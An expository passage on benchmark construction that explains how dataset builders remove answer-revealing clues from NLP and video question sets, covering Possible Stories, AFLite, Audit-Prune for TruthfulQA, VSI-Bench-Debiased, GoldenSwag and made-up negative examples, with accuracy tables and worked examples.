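A builder can arrange the task so that an option containing a clue is right for one question and wrong for the next, instead of asking writers to avoid clues. Ashida and Sugawara (2022) did this with short stories in *Possible Stories*. They removed the last sentence of each story, had three or four workers write alternative endings, and used three of these and the original as the options. Two more workers then each wrote two questions about these four endings, and each worker's two questions had different right answers.

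One story is about Cindy, who puts up a fence to protect her vegetables from groundhogs. In one ending she has a good harvest, and in another something other than the groundhogs eats the vegetables. The first ending is right for the question "What would be the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops?", while the second is right for a question with the premise that there were other hungry animals. Unlike in the story cloze task, workers did not have to write a deliberately bad ending.

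Ashida and Sugawara trained DeBERTa, a 2021 language model, on this dataset and three others, withholding parts of the input. Besides RACE, they used QuAIL and CosmosQA, two crowdsourced multiple-choice datasets about short texts. These are the accuracies in %:

| Dataset | Options only | No question | No passage | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 29.1 | 33.4 | 86.4 | 88.5 |
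| QuAIL | 39.6 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 81.7 |
| RACE | 46.6 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 87.9 |
| CosmosQA | 57.2 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 87.8 |

A model that sees only the options can score above 25% on Possible Stories, because several questions about a story can have the same right answer. Based on the paper's counts, always choosing the ending that is most often right for each story could score about 50%. The actual options-only score was 29.1%, which suggests that the endings' wording gives little hint of which one is most often right. The researchers also applied Gardner and colleagues' z-test to the words in the options. They found 84 words in CosmosQA that were linked to right answers strongly enough to pass the corrected threshold, and none in Possible Stories. But Possible Stories has only 3,404 training questions, and z grows with the amount of data, so the test could have missed weak links.

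More than half of the test questions are "what" questions, so the dataset has a narrow range of openings. Its options contain few clues, but its weakness is that most questions can be answered without the story. DeBERTa lost only two points when the story was removed (the "No passage" column), because matching the question with an ending was usually enough. For example, anyone can tell that a good harvest is the most positive outcome for crops. One worker complained that it was practically impossible to write questions that required the story.

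### Filtering out what a model finds easy

Once the questions exist, a builder can remove those that seem to contain clues. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", does this without anyone having to say what the clues are. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it for WinoGrande, and it works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part.
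2. Use the model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
3. Train many simple linear classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding, each on a different random sample of items. Each classifier then predicts the answers to the items outside its sample.
4. Give each item a score equal to the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
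6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the remaining items until too few of them reach the threshold.

Each round of filtering for WinoGrande used 64 classifiers, each trained on 10,000 items, and removed up to 500 items that the classifiers had got right at least 75% of the time. This reduced the dataset from about 47,000 items to 12,282. People still answered 94% of WinoGrande correctly, compared with 79.1% for the best model at the time.

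Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which items contained a clue. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which a linear classifier cannot separate, and added numbers that revealed the class of 75% of the points. On the version with the widest separation, filtering mostly removed the clue and left the real task intact. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

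In real data nobody knows which items contain a clue, and the results are harder to interpret. These are the accuracies on SNLI, in %, for models trained and tested on each version:

| | Full dataset | Training on a random subset of the filtered size | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypotheses only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

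The smaller amount of training data explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that reported scores may be inflated, but human scores also fell by ten points, so the filter did more than remove clues. One of the items it removed pairs a caption about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis "A man smiles". A competent reader should get this right because the hypothesis follows directly from the caption. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of filter can discard such items.

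The items that AFLite keeps can have doubtful labels, because classifiers often fail to predict such labels and AFLite keeps the items that are hard to predict. One of these items pairs "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with "A man giving a speech". The official label is neutral, but many people would say that the second sentence follows from the first.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that this happens systematically. They filtered only the evaluation questions of SNLI, MultiNLI, CosmosQA and SocialIQA, using 18 models in turn to produce the embeddings. The filtered sets contained a disproportionate number of items that human annotators disagreed on. Models also did especially badly on sets filtered with the same pretrained model, so the choice of filter can put one of the models being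 compared at a disadvantage.

The ranking of models also changed with the filter. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores all lie between 35 and 45%, a few more correct answers can move a model several places. On the two question-answering datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

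Filtering may be more useful for training data. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on either the full SNLI or a filtered version, then tested it on HANS, a set of inference items in which shared words are misleading. Filtering raised its accuracy in one category from 28.2% to 46.3%, whereas training on a random subset of the same size gave 19.6%. Filtering made little difference on two other test sets.

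### Removing a known clue

If a builder knows what the clue is, a narrower filter can leave more of the fair items alone. Audit-Prune, which Namjoo and colleagues developed for the two-option version of TruthfulQA, targets the six features of their earlier test, such as the number of negations and the number of words. It starts by training the six-feature classifier on all the pairs of answers. It then gives each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the clues:

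b = Σ |β_f| × |Δz_f|

Here β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, and Δz_f is the difference between the right and wrong answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for length, and that right answers generally have more negations and are longer. In one pair, the right answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than the wrong one but is shorter. The pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the length difference adds nothing because it goes against the general pattern.

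The program removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, and recalculates all the scores. It repeats these steps until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC above the limit. Retraining after each removal was needed to reach the limit. When Namjoo and colleagues calculated the scores only once and removed pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.58.

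Audit-Prune produced TruthfulQA-476, which keeps 476 of the 790 pairs. On this subset, the six features give an AUC of 0.528, down from 0.715, and an accuracy of 52.2%, down from 68.9%. AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 when it kept the same number of pairs, but the comparison favours Audit-Prune because the test measures the features that Audit-Prune targets. The ranking of 14 language models stayed much the same as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

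Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether classifiers trained on the smaller set learned less of the pattern. They retrained the nine text classifiers from their earlier experiment and tested them on the 131 pairs with reversed clues. Eight of the nine improved. The weakest rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. On ordinary factual questions, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

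Audit-Prune targets only these six features, so other clues may remain in the smaller set. It also removes good questions whose right answer is naturally "no". Rewriting the answers would save those questions, but someone would then have to check that the rewriting had not changed whether each answer was true.

### Pruning image and video benchmarks

Brown and colleagues wanted to remove questions that a model could answer after training on a benchmark's text alone. Their algorithm, which resembles AFLite, repeats a text-only test like the one described earlier and removes the most predictable questions each time.

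Filters written by hand for each type of question removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench to produce the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased. One filter targets questions about object size where the answer is close to the average for that kind of object. A dishwasher's size, for example, is easy to guess without the video because dishwashers hardly vary.

Brown and colleagues tested the result with a video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions. Removing the questions lowered the model's score from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, which widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the improvement depended on which questions they removed. The automatic algorithm widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points when it removed the same share of questions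 within each type.

The gap widened substantially for only two of the models Brown and colleagues tested, the two that scored highest without video. On MMMU, where they had found no learnable regularities, removing 100 questions with the algorithm was no better than removing 100 at random. The hand-written filters also changed what VSI-Bench measures, because they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against treating the new version as a direct replacement. They did not repeat the text-only training on it to see what clues remained.

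### Clues that survive cleaning

GoldenSwag shows why that last check matters. It is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to correct the original's flaws. Models score lower on it than on HellaSwag when prompted with only the options. But when Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer from the options alone, as they had done for MMLU-Pro, it scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

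One possible reason is that HellaSwag's model-written endings share some trace of the model that wrote them, which another model can learn to recognise in training. Removing badly written items could make that trace more consistent. Chandak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Traces of made-up negatives

Many datasets need negative examples, such as unanswerable questions or passages that lack a necessary fact. Builders often make these by altering positive examples, and the alteration can reveal which examples are negative. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in tests of whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question.

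Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. One passage identifies the director as Ana Ruiz, and another gives her birthplace as Lyon. A dataset builder can create a negative example, in which the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, by deleting the second passage. But the remaining passages have less in common with the question. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several passages, a classifier that used only features such as word overlap and length detected a missing passage with an AUC of 0.922.

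Changing the name in the second passage to Eva Stein avoids this problem because the passage remains but is no longer about the director. The same classifier's AUC fell to 0.568. But the new name may look out of place in a passage about someone else. On HotpotQA, Han and colleagues used a language model to rate the probability of each passage's text separately. This method cannot detect whether two passages name the same person, yet it distinguished original from broken sets with an AUC of 0.997.

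To separate the two effects, they also changed the name to Eva Stein in both passages, which left the evidence complete but edited. The simplest of their trained systems scored the original set above this edited one in 93% of pairs, although both contained enough evidence. It scored the complete edited set above the broken one in only 69%, but the complete set had two edited passages and the broken set had one. When the researchers edited two passages in both, the 69% rose to about 91%. The system therefore responded to both the broken link and the editing, and the researchers could not tell from its original AUC of 0.995 how much it relied on each.

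Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, found a similar problem in fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Some examples of insufficient evidence contain only a placeholder saying that there is no evidence, while others use an unrelated passage or one that resembles the claim but does not settle it. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa on one of these kinds at a time and tested it on the others.

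After training on placeholders, the model recognised every placeholder in the test but none of 54 difficult examples that people had confirmed as insufficient. Training on unrelated passages raised the share it recognised to 21.6%, and training on passages that resembled the claim raised it to 69.1%. The model trained on unrelated passages mostly mistook insufficient evidence for support, probably because the evidence and the claim were about the same subject. Training on a mixture of these kinds of examples helped but did not remove the differences between them.

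Difficult negatives bring a different risk, which is that some will be mislabeled. Two annotators checked 250 candidates for the hard category and found that 10.8% were not valid examples of insufficient evidence. Some of these passages supported or refuted the claim, and others were ambiguous. Dataset builders who use difficult negatives instead of obvious ones therefore have to pay people to check them.

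### Correcting the model instead

Researchers can also leave the dataset alone and change how a model learns from it. In one approach described by Le Bras and colleagues, researchers first train a weak model on the clue alone, for example on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. They then train the main model to account for the weak model's errors, so that it gains little by learning the same clue. This usually requires knowing the clue in advance. Methods built for VQA-CP also showed that a model can learn to reverse a pattern instead of ignoring it. Even when the correction works, it applies only to the model that receives it, and as Sakaguchi and colleagues point out, the makers of a benchmark cannot force future models to avoid its clues. The test questions and answers don't change, so a rule that always picks the longest option in TVQA would still score 30%.
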